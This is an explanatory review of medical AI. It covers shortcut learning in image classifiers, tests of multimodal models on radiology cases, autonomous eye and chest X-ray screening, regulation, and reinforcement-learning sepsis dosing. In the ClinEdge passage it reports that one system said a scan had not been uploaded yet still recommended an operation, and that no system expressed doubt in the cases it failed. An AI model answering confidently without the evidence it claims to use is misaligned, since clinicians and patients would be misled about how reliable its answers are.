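Doctors sometimes draw on the skin beside a mole before removing it, and a classifier trained on photographs of such moles can learn to associate the ink with melanoma. HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Be More Prone to Errors in Image-Based Diagnoses Than Clinicians* reports that surgical markings raised one skin classifier's false-positive rate by 40 percent. The article gives no starting rate, so it's hard to tell how many extra false alarms this meant. Doctors tend to mark the moles that worry them, so the ink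 is a meaningful clue in the training photographs. But a program that relies on it partly reproduces the doctor's suspicion, which makes it a poor second opinion.

Chest drains cause a more dangerous error in classifiers that detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube to let out the trapped air, and many films labelled as pneumothorax show this tube, which is much easier to see than a small collapse. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tested classifiers on two large public collections of chest X-rays and found that performance fell when the films with drains were left out.

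This resembles the asthma problem, because the record already reflects the patient's treatment. A patient with a drain has usually been diagnosed. The program is needed for the emergency patient whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed. Zech and colleagues point out that a program that looks for the drain might clear her because she doesn't have one.

### Whether networks and radiologists use the same features

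These cases show that a network can use a clue that a radiologist would ignore. In a *Scientific Reports* study described by HealthITAnalytics, researchers tested whether networks and radiologists also differ when they look for the same disease in the same images. They blurred mammograms at nine strengths, using a filter that removes fine detail but leaves broader shapes. Ten radiologists and a set of neural networks then judged 720 examinations for two possible signs of breast cancer, microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium) and soft tissue lesions.

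For microcalcifications, blurring made both the radiologists and the networks less confident and less accurate, so the researchers couldn't conclude that radiologists and networks used different features. For soft tissue lesions, blurring hurt the networks but had almost no effect on the radiologists. The networks must have depended on fine detail that the radiologists didn't need.

The researchers also asked seven radiologists to mark the most suspicious regions in 120 of the examinations, then blurred the images either only inside or only outside those regions. For soft tissue lesions, blurring outside the regions reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring inside them reduced it less. This suggests that much of the information the networks used lay outside the areas the radiologists found suspicious.

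The study is good evidence of a difference between the networks and radiologists, but it doesn't establish whether the networks' features were shortcuts. Fine texture far from a lump could be a trace of the scanner, or it could be a real sign of disease that people can't see, which would be a reason to use the network. To find out which, researchers would have to check whether the texture still predicts cancer on other machines and in other hospitals. Even if it does, slight blurring would still affect the networks more than radiologists.

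### Tests that expose a shortcut

Developers usually hold back a random sample of their films and test the program on those. This test can show that a program has merely memorised its training films, but it can't reveal a shortcut, because the held-back films have the same markers, machines and mix of hospitals. Zech and colleagues measured their 0.931 properly, on films that the network had never seen.

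Testing a classifier at a new hospital is an improvement, but it can miss shortcuts that also work there. Some classifiers seem to pass, such as the one in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022), which its developers tested on four clinical datasets covering 15,097 patients. In the Valencia collection, 58% of the COVID-19 films were taken with the beam passing from front to back, a view typical of portable machines, compared with 5% of the other films. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise this view, and the patient's sex, in films from elsewhere. If sicker patients get portable X-rays everywhere, a program that detects the view will appear to detect the disease. Classifiers that rely on drains or ink could pass the test for the same reason.

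A fall in performance at a new hospital doesn't prove that a classifier relied on a shortcut. The patients may be different, or the people who labelled the films may have used different standards. At Mount Sinai, a film counted as pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, which was a looser rule than at the other two hospitals. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 classifier whose AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations. For example, they counted a Valencia film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, and the performance gap remained.

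Another test is to hide part of the image. If a program can still diagnose a lung disease with the lungs blacked out, it must be using information elsewhere in the image. *MultiCOVID* compared networks given the whole X-ray, only the lungs, or everything except the lungs, and all three had accuracies between 67% and 74%. This suggests that the networks relied on clues unrelated to disease, although some information outside the lungs, such as heart size, may be medically relevant.

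Masking parts of an X-ray reveals shortcuts better than it removes them. Dhont and colleagues blacked out everything except the lungs before training, so that the networks couldn't use text or markers at the edges. Performance on the mixed collection hardly changed, and the bias remained. They concluded that the collections differed in overall brightness, contrast or noise, which affects the lungs as much as the rest of the film. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* points out that the outline of the lungs could itself reveal the diagnosis, because the software that draws it may fail more often when pneumonia blurs their borders. That study replaced the outlines with rectangles and found no significant difference in the collection it checked.

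The most convincing test is to change only the suspected clue, as in the marker swap, but someone has to think of the clue first. Heat maps can suggest where to look, but Dhont and colleagues found that networks with similar scores often had very different maps. A difference in contrast across the whole film also can't be swapped out as neatly as a marker. Passing the test shows only that the program doesn't depend much on the clues people thought to try.

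### Models that read both images and text

General-purpose models such as ChatGPT now accept medical images along with written questions. They are not trained to make one diagnosis from one collection of labelled films, so they may be less likely to rely on simple clues about which hospital an image came from. But they can answer from the accompanying text, such as the patient's history or the list of possible answers, without reading the image properly.

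In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) showed radiologists, trainees and five models 50 difficult scans without any clinical history and asked for a single diagnosis for each. In the August 2025 results, partly correct answers earned half marks.

| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Radiologists (four) | 83% |
| Trainees (four) | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
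| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The trainees' score may be too low, since the paper also gives them 53–58% on each of the three types of scan, but they beat every model either way. In tests through OpenAI's programming interface, letting GPT-5 reason for longer raised its score only from 25% to 26% and took six times as long.

The models' written reasoning contained some mistakes that radiologists also make, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, but other mistakes were stranger. GPT-5 missed a swelling at the lower end of a ureter, then reported many cysts in kidneys that looked normal. In another case, it listed several abnormalities in a chest X-ray but concluded that the X-ray was normal. It also tended to mistake rare chest conditions for common ones such as pneumonia. Datta and colleagues suspect that this is because common conditions dominate the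 public image collections used in training. If so, the error resembles the hospital shortcut, because the model relies on how common a disease was in its training data instead of on evidence from the scan.

These models are now more than a year old. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven newer systems on 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics, chosen because each contained a trap. The systems passed 47 of 224 assessments, or 21%. Microsoft Copilot and Sarvam 105B each passed 8 cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5 and Perplexity Sonar 2.0 each passed 7, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and DeepSeek Vision each passed 5. The differences between systems were too small to rank them. The results also don't show that models have got worse since RadLE, because the cases and the marking were different.

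All seven systems failed on eleven cases, often in the same way. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same hidden second fracture. Sharma and colleagues think the systems share these failures because they were trained on similar data, and warn that using another company's model is "not really a second opinion".

The warning is sensible, but the evidence for a common cause is weaker than it looks. Pairs of systems agreed on 74% of verdicts, compared with the 67% expected if they had failed independently, but that calculation treats every case as equally hard. In 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option, but this was more likely because the researchers had taken several of the wrong options from the systems' own answers to open questions. No doctors took the same test, so the results don't show which errors doctors would also have made.

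One case directly tested whether the systems relied on the text by pairing a film with a history that contradicted it. All seven systems chose the correct option, which would have earned them perfect scores on an ordinary multiple-choice test, but the graders failed three of them for misreading the film.

A system can answer without seeing an image it was supposed to use. In a pelvic injury case, the researchers provided a CT scan, but DeepSeek Vision responded that the scan had not been uploaded and still chose an operation, which was the wrong one. None of the systems expressed doubt, asked for a better image or declined to answer in any case that it failed.

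The direct test is to ask the same questions without the images, much as researchers blacked out the lungs. If a model scores nearly as well without them, its original score is weak evidence of its ability to read images. ClinEdge doesn't include this comparison. In its one case without an image, the written description was enough to explain the patient's harmless condition, but six of the seven systems still recommended tests for a serious disease. Removing the images would also show whether a model reports that an image is missing, which matters in ordinary use because uploads fail. During the ClinEdge tests, an X-ray of a patient with two fractures failed to upload to Perplexity.

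## Eye scans and chest X-rays read with no doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. It was the first time the agency had let an AI system in any field of medicine diagnose patients without a clinician also interpreting the image. Unlike the chatbots that Sharma and colleagues tested, IDx-DR cannot give a diagnosis until its photographs pass a quality check. Other programs now issue reports on chest X-rays that look normal. With either kind of program, a patient can be sent home before any doctor has seen the image.

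### How IDx-DR reads an eye

Diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended. IDx-DR therefore runs in ordinary doctors' offices, where these patients already go.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system works. A staff member photographs each eye twice, once centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and once on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. One algorithm checks whether the four photographs show the right part of the retina and have adequate focus, exposure and colour balance. If they fail, the staff member tries again. After three failures, the staff member widens the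 pupils with eye drops and gets three more attempts. If the photographs still fail, the program reports "insufficient quality" and gives no diagnosis.

Photographs that pass go to a second algorithm, which has separate detectors for the signs eye doctors look for, including tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding, and fatty deposits (exudates). Engineers trained these detectors on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another learned algorithm combines their outputs into a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient has more than mild disease. American ophthalmologists recommend yearly checks for patients with mild disease and consider treatment for anything worse, so the answer corresponds to a choice between the two.

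This design probably makes shortcuts harder to learn than for the chest X-ray classifiers, which were trained on whole films. A detector trained on small patches with and without bleeding has less opportunity to learn to recognize which clinic took the photograph, though it still could. Abràmoff and colleagues add that the same lesions indicate disease in every ethnic group, and they found no significant effect of race or sex on accuracy.

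The program raised more false alarms in people under 65. The inner surface of a younger retina is often shiny, and the researchers think the program mistook reflections for exudates. An eye doctor would probably recognise a reflection and avoid this error, but the trial didn't test doctors on the same patients.

### The trial

Between January and July 2017, 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye disease took part in a trial of IDx-DR at ten primary care practices. The staff who operated the program had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same patients and scanned their retinas to measure thickness. Experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the program's results. The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software before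 the first patient arrived and kept the results from the company until the end.

Of the 819 people the researchers could fully analyse, 198 had more than mild disease, and the program detected 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, against goals of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial didn't establish that the true figure is above 85%. It did rule out 75%, the level defined as failure in the statistical plan.

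An almost identical version had reached 97% in the laboratory. Part of the drop came from beginners taking the photographs, and part came from judging the program against a stricter standard. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same photographs that the program read. In the trial, the graders saw more than twice as much of the retina, so they could find disease that didn't appear in the program's photographs.

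In three earlier studies, eye specialists who examined the eye directly detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading standard. Those studies had different patients, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 87% figure, but 87% is clearly not low for this task.

Suppose 10,000 people take the test and 10% of them have more than mild disease. With the trial's sensitivity and specificity, the results would be:

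| | Referred | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 872 | 128 | 1,000 |
| No or mild disease | 837 | 8,163 | 9,000 |

The program would miss 128 people, wrongly refer 837 and correctly clear 8,163. Nearly half of the people it refers would not have the disease, and about one in 65 of those it clears would have it. A patient who is wrongly referred sees an eye doctor, who examines her before treating anything, while a patient who is missed goes home thinking her eyes are fine.

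Most of the missed patients would not be in immediate danger. Judging by the photographs, only one of the 25 people the program missed in the trial had sight-threatening disease. When the researchers also counted swelling that only the thickness scan revealed, the program missed 4 of the 51 patients with sight-threatening disease. A test the following year might catch the milder cases in time. But if the program missed someone because of a lasting feature of her eye, it may well miss her again, so two yearly tests are not as good as two independent opinions.

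The table's figures also hold only if every photograph is readable. In the trial, 33 of 852 people (3.9%) got no diagnosis even after the extra attempts, equivalent to about 390 in 10,000. Ten of the 33 had more than mild disease, and a program that treated unreadable photographs as healthy would have missed all ten.

The strongest argument for IDx-DR is that it could reach more patients, which matters more than its exact sensitivity. If half of the 1,000 people with the disease never see an eye doctor, even a doctor who made no mistakes would find only 500 of them. A program that reached all 1,000 would find 872.

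### What eye screening had achieved by 2026

The maker has since renamed itself Digital Diagnostics and the product LumineticsCore, the name used in *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the company's count of more than 1,000 clinics using the product. It also reports that the manufacturer, not the clinician, assumes liability by contract, an arrangement it calls "innovative but exceptional". A family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph could hardly check the program's answer, so holding her responsible for it would be odd.

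There is some direct evidence that autonomous screening gets more people tested. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, it raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100% in a randomised trial named ACCESS. No comparable trial has yet shown that it reduces sight loss.

The same paper reports that EyeArt, a competitor of IDx-DR that the FDA cleared in 2020, had a sensitivity of 95.7% on 30,405 screening episodes in England. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of another competitor, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. Employees of AEYE-DS's maker were among the researchers, and much of the evidence on these systems still comes from the companies that sell them.

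### Google's system in Thai clinics

Google tried a similar program in Thailand, which then had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses in the clinics photographed patients' eyes, made a first assessment and sent the photographs to an ophthalmologist. Some nurses could judge the photographs better than others, so a program that gave an immediate answer had an obvious use.

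In laboratory tests, programs that read eye scans for diabetic retinopathy had sensitivity and specificity above 90%. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested one on 25,326 images from Thailand's own screening programme. All of those images were gradable, so the test couldn't show how often a clinic would produce unreadable ones.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. The program rejected about a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing many patients a day, often in rooms they couldn't darken, and the pictures came out dim or blurred. Some nurses complained that they could read images the program had rejected.

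Under the referral rule, patients whose photographs failed the check had to see an ophthalmologist, just like patients with signs of disease. For many, this meant travelling to a hospital on another day. Beede and colleagues report that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part to spare them an unnecessary journey. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

In the American trial, only 64.7% of participants got acceptable photographs on the first attempt. Repeated attempts, and eye drops for about a quarter of participants, reduced the failures to 3.9%, which suggests that Google's quality check was not simply too strict. Refusing to read a poor image is a useful safeguard where staff have time to take another one and a specialist is within reach, but in a crowded clinic far from a hospital it can keep people away from screening.

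A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 Thai patients up to March 2020. The program was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, so it could work well outside the laboratory. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, including those with unreadable images or poor eyesight. Because retina specialists checked every image as a precaution, the study didn't test the program as an autonomous system.

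### Deciding that a chest X-ray is normal

Patients do get chest X-rays, but there aren't enough radiologists to read them. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. A program that dealt with the normal ones would shorten the queue, if people could agree on what counts as normal. Many older patients have old scars or other harmless changes, and a program that sends all of their X-rays to a radiologist saves very little work.

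Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, used a wider category, "unremarkable", for films that were completely normal or showed only findings from a list the researchers had set in advance. They adapted a commercial program that can detect up to 124 findings. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* reports that 39 of these counted as unremarkable, so the other 85 should stop a film from being cleared.

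The program gives each of the 85 findings a score $s_k(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the highest score becomes the score of the whole film:

$$r(x) = \max_{k=1,\dots,85} s_k(x)$$

It clears the film if $r(x)$ is below a threshold $t$. One suspicious finding is enough to send the film to a radiologist.

The researchers ran it on films from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists judged 1,231 of the films remarkable and 730 unremarkable. With the counts that ConsultantLive gives for each threshold, one can work out how much reading the program would save:

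| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films cleared by mistake | Share of all films removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | 24 | 21% |

Going from 99.9% to 99% doubles the work saved but adds eleven misses. Going from 99% to 98% doubles the misses again and saves hardly any more work, so 99% looks like the better choice on these films. A different hospital might need a different threshold, because the researchers found these thresholds and measured the results on the same films. The Adelaide hip-fracture program showed that a fixed threshold can perform badly in a new setting.

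### How serious the misses were

A count of misses doesn't distinguish a missed tumour from a missed worn joint, so Plesner's team compared the program with the hospitals' original radiology reports by the severity of their misses. The reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%, and the researchers set the program to match. At that level, the program and the reports had each missed 158 abnormal films. A chest radiologist then graded every miss without knowing which had made it. He graded a miss as critical if he would, for example, phone the referring doctor at once or ask for follow-up imaging, as clinically significant if it called for some action, and as insignificant if it called for none.

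| Severity of miss | Program | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

The program made about twice as many critical misses, the only one of the three differences that was statistically significant. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests that radiologists, unlike the program, interpret an X-ray in light of the patient's situation. The scoring rule may also contribute, because a high score means that a finding is probably present, and a faint but deadly finding can score lower than an obvious harmless one.

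Radiologists sometimes leave a trivial finding out of a report on purpose, and the study would count that as a miss. If this happened often, the radiologists noticed more than 87.2% of the abnormal films, and the researchers set the program's sensitivity unfairly low.

Nobody proposes to run the program at 87.2% sensitivity. At 95.4% or above, it had no more critical misses than the reports, and at 99% it had 12 misses of any severity, fewer than the 14 critical misses in the reports. An autonomous program whose mistakes are worse on average can still be as safe as a radiologist, but it has to make far fewer of them, so equal sensitivity isn't a good enough standard.

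RSNA also shows individual films, and the errors on them don't resemble the strange failures of the COVID-19 classifiers. The program and the radiology report both missed a barely visible broken rib, the program at every threshold. The program caught enlarged lymph nodes in a 30-year-old woman that the report missed. On a 67-year-old woman's film, the radiologist noticed a shadow suspicious enough to order a CT scan. The program would have cleared that film at 98% sensitivity, but not at 99%.

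### Evidence from ordinary hospital work

The Danish films were old. The best recent evidence comes from *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which tested a commercial program at five British hospital sites for a year. In this silent trial, the program processed new films as they came in, but its output didn't affect anyone's care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 films (20%) as normal.

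The radiologists' reports disagreed with the program on roughly 750 of those films. Of these disagreements, 412 came from errors by the software that had sorted the reports. Experts reviewed the rest and found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly abnormalities that were subtle or partly hidden by other structures in the chest.

Storey and colleagues put the rate of significant misses at 0.05% of all films, but for a patient whose film no radiologist will read, the relevant rate is 31 out of 12,422, or about one in 400. This may be too low, because the review covered only films on which the report and the program disagreed, and so could not catch abnormalities that both missed. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) reports an earlier British test on films that family doctors had requested. The software in that test also cleared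 20% of films, 36 of them wrongly, but the auditing radiologists considered none of the missed abnormalities clinically significant.

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) are more enthusiastic. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, they review 11 studies and conclude that programs that read chest X-rays autonomously are ready for clinical practice, although only two of the studies were prospective and they rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Pooled sensitivity was 97.8% and pooled specificity was 94.8%, but the margin of error for specificity ran from 53% to 99.7%, which is too wide to give a useful estimate of how much work a hospital would save.

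The review relies heavily on a Moscow study by some of the same researchers. The study's program cleared 54.8% of 575,549 screening films, including, supposedly, every healthy one. This is hard to believe because it would mean that all 260,058 films the program didn't clear (45%) were abnormal, while the review's introduction puts the usual share of abnormal films in screening at 1% to 20%. The study seems more likely to have counted films as abnormal because the program had not cleared them. The 290 misses it reports are more informative, but its specificity (the share of healthy films cleared) should be disregarded.

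ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is the best-known product of this kind and was the first autonomous imaging program to get a European CE mark in class IIb (medium-to-high risk). Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a 2023 Danish study in which ChestLink detected 99.1% of abnormal films, while the radiology reports detected 72.3%. The reports' figure was low partly because the study counted any chronic change as abnormal. This strict definition also limited ChestLink's usefulness. It cleared 28% of the normal films, but most of the patients had something abnormal, so this came to less than 9% of all films. According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* (2023), its only critical miss was a faint pneumonia that the radiologist also missed.

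The Swedish imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 (Sectra, 2026). Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* advertises a version of the program that signs off normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and sends the rest to the usual worklist. Sectra recommends this version to hospitals that already use a semi-autonomous one. At a new site, Oxipit first runs the program on the hospital's old X-rays to estimate how many it could clear with high certainty. One early customer was a clinic in Kaunas, where the program sorts X-rays from routine check-ups of employees and drivers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. These check-ups are a sensible place to start because most of the people are healthy.

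### What the regulators allowed

These systems are authorised only for narrow uses. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only to check them for that disease. Its trial excluded anyone with blurred vision or earlier eye treatment. ChestLink reads only adult chest X-rays and reports only those without abnormalities.

Each program's decision is final only when it clears the patient. If IDx-DR finds disease or can't read the photographs, a specialist examines the patient. If ChestLink doesn't clear a film, a radiologist reads it. Because a doctor checks these cases, false alarms mostly waste time, and developers can accept many of them in order to miss fewer sick patients.

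In the United States, IDx-DR went through the De Novo route, which is for low-to-moderate-risk devices with no predecessor. Once the FDA has authorised such a device, makers of later devices can use a shorter procedure by showing that theirs are substantially equivalent to it. In the European Union, an independent body must assess a class IIb device before the maker can sell it. A CE mark then lets the maker sell it throughout the European Economic Area.

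The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight, though it doesn't require a doctor to approve every result. These duties have been postponed to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

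A licence to sell a device doesn't always give hospitals permission to use it autonomously. Nash and colleagues explain that autonomous reporting is currently illegal in Britain because radiation rules require a human to sign each report. Data protection law would also let patients opt out of it. In a survey they cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

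### Findings outside the question

A program that checks for one disease is easier to test, but patients may have others. In the IDx-DR trial, the reading centre noticed an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people. The program did not flag six of them, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. It also did not flag 13 of the 26 people with deposits or thinning that can be signs of macular degeneration, another eye disease. The patients it did flag were lucky in a sense, because it had referred them for retinopathy rather than for these signs.

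These were not errors by the trial's standard, because IDx-DR was not meant to detect glaucoma. The researchers also note that there is less evidence that screening for these diseases is useful. But a correct result can still do harm, because a patient who hears that the test found nothing may think someone has examined her eyes and skip the examination that would have found the glaucoma.

Programs that read chest X-rays often lack the reason for the request. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if his X-ray is normal. A radiologist who read the request could recommend the scan, but a program given only the X-ray would correctly report it as normal without suggesting a CT.

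### Checking and changing the software

When radiologists read every film, a hospital can compare their reports with the program's output. Autonomous reporting removes that check. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared films, which is a good idea, but a small sample could fail to reveal a rise in the program's miss rate. If radiologists at the five British sites had read a random 5% of the 12,422 films that the program cleared, they would have read about 620 films and expected to find one or two of the 31 significant misses. If a new X-ray machine had doubled the miss rate, the sample would probably have contained about three, too few to distinguish the increase from chance.

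Developers can fix faults by updating the software, but an update may also create new ones. The trial results for IDx-DR apply to the version that the outside firm locked in 2017. When the company developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one photograph of each eye instead of two, it ran a new study at eight practices in 2023, as *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes. But running a new trial for every small change would delay repairs to known faults.

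The FDA's compromise is the predetermined change control plan, on which it issued final guidance in December 2024. A maker can submit a list of the changes it intends to make, along with the tests each new version must pass and an assessment of the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Any other significant change still needs a new application. The AI Act has a similar exception for changes the maker specified before the first assessment.

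How well this works depends on the tests in the plan. A new version could match the old one's sensitivity and specificity and still miss some patients the old version would have caught. To notice this, the maker would have to run both versions on the same images and review every case where their answers differ.

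## Learned treatment doses and alarms for sepsis

Programs that read eye scans and chest X-rays decide whether a patient needs to see a doctor. A program that sets doses directly affects the patient's body, and each dose changes what the next one should be. Researchers have often used sepsis to develop such programs because intensive care units collect a lot of data on sepsis patients and doctors disagree about how to treat them.

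In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* cites an estimate of 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths worldwide in 2017, about a fifth of all deaths. Blood pressure can fall so low that the organs don't get enough blood. Doctors can raise the pressure with fluid from a drip, which fills the blood vessels, or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow them. Excess fluid builds up in the lungs and other tissues, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke.

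According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors have traditionally aimed for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluid first and adding vasopressors if the pressure stays low. But the best balance between the two is still disputed, and doctors have to choose again every few hours.

### How the AI Clinician learned to choose doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described the AI Clinician, a program that makes this choice, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It uses reinforcement learning, a method for finding the sequence of decisions that earns the most reward. A program that plays games can learn this way by trial and error, but nobody could let a program experiment on patients, so the AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital.

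The researchers took up to 72 hours of data from each stay and divided it into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 measurements, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and the drugs already given. Software then grouped steps with similar measurements into 750 states. The program uses only the patient's current state, not how she reached it.

For each drug, the program can choose no dose or one of four dose ranges. The fluid ranges are up to 50 ml, 50–180 ml, 180–530 ml and more than 530 ml over four hours. Five options for fluid and five for vasopressors give 25 possible actions.

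The researchers next counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action. If 200 patients in one state received a certain action, and 30 of them were in a particular new state four hours later, the program would estimate the chance of that change as 15%. These estimates make up a simulated intensive care unit, in which a patient moves from state to state until she survives or dies. Survival for 90 days earns +100 points, death earns −100, and nothing before then earns or loses points.

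A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action $\pi(s)$ to every state $s$. Its value in a state is the reward that a patient starting there can expect on average:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

Here $T$ is the estimated chance of moving to state $s'$, $R$ is the reward for arriving there, and $\gamma$, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. If 90% of patients in a state survive at the next step and 10% die, the value of that state is $0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 100 = 80$. A state that always leads to this one has a value of $0.99 \times 80 = 79.2$.

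The program starts with a random policy and calculates the value of every state. It then switches to the action with the highest expected value in each state and repeats both steps until no switch improves the policy. As a precaution, the researchers left out any transition that appeared fewer than five times in the records.

They tested the finished policy on records from 79,073 stays in 128 other American intensive care units. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. The doctors had given vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time.

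### Scoring a policy without treating anyone

To find out whether these doses were better, the researchers had to estimate how patients would have done under a policy that no doctor had followed. The obvious method, running the policy in the simulated intensive care unit, makes the policy look better than it is. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, learned a similar policy from the same Boston database. Their simulation gave it a higher score than a policy would get if every patient survived and stays were of average length.

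The AI Clinician's developers used importance weighting instead. It takes real patients and gives the most weight to those whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. A patient's weight is

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where the top of each fraction is the chance that the new policy would choose the action $a_t$ the patient received in state $s_t$, and the bottom is the chance that doctors would. The policy's score is the weighted average of the patients' rewards.

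For scoring, the developers assumed that the policy would choose its preferred action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% evenly among the other 24 actions. In an invented example, two patients each have two treatment decisions, and each action they receive is one that doctors choose half the time. Patient A receives the policy's preferred action both times and survives, while Patient B receives it only the first time and dies.

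| | First decision | Second decision | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.99 / 0.5 | 0.99 / 0.5 | 3.92 | +100 |
| Patient B | 0.99 / 0.5 | 0.0004 / 0.5 | 0.0016 | −100 |

The doctors' average reward is 0, because one patient lived and one died. The policy scores 99.9, because patient A counts about 2,400 times as much as patient B. The comparison would be fair if doctors had tossed a coin at the second decision and there were thousands of such patients. But if patient B's doctor chose differently because the patient was visibly getting worse, the score mainly reflects that patient A was less ill.

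In the 128 other units, the doctors scored 56.9 and the AI Clinician 84.5. If we ignore the small discount for later rewards, a score of $V$ corresponds to a death rate of $(100 - V)/200$, or about 22% for the doctors and 8% for the program. The discount makes these rates somewhat too high (16.4% of the patients actually died in hospital), but the scores still imply that the program would prevent more than half of the deaths. That would be surprising from better doses of two familiar treatments, since attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new ones had failed for more than a decade. The developers hoped for less, writing that even a small percentage reduction in deaths would save tens of thousands of lives a year.

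### Who is left in the calculation

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, checked how many patients such a score depends on. Of their 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the policy's preferred action at every step. These patients had stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. The AI Clinician's developers allowed their policy a 1% chance of choosing something else, which gives every patient some weight, but patients like B still contribute almost nothing.

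The patients who remain can also be unusually healthy. In the 2018 tests of the AI Clinician, a policy of never giving either drug scored better than the doctors in most runs. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) took this as a sign that the scoring was flawed. They argued that a program can raise its score by disagreeing with doctors on the hardest cases, because patients who die despite good care then count against the doctors but not the program.

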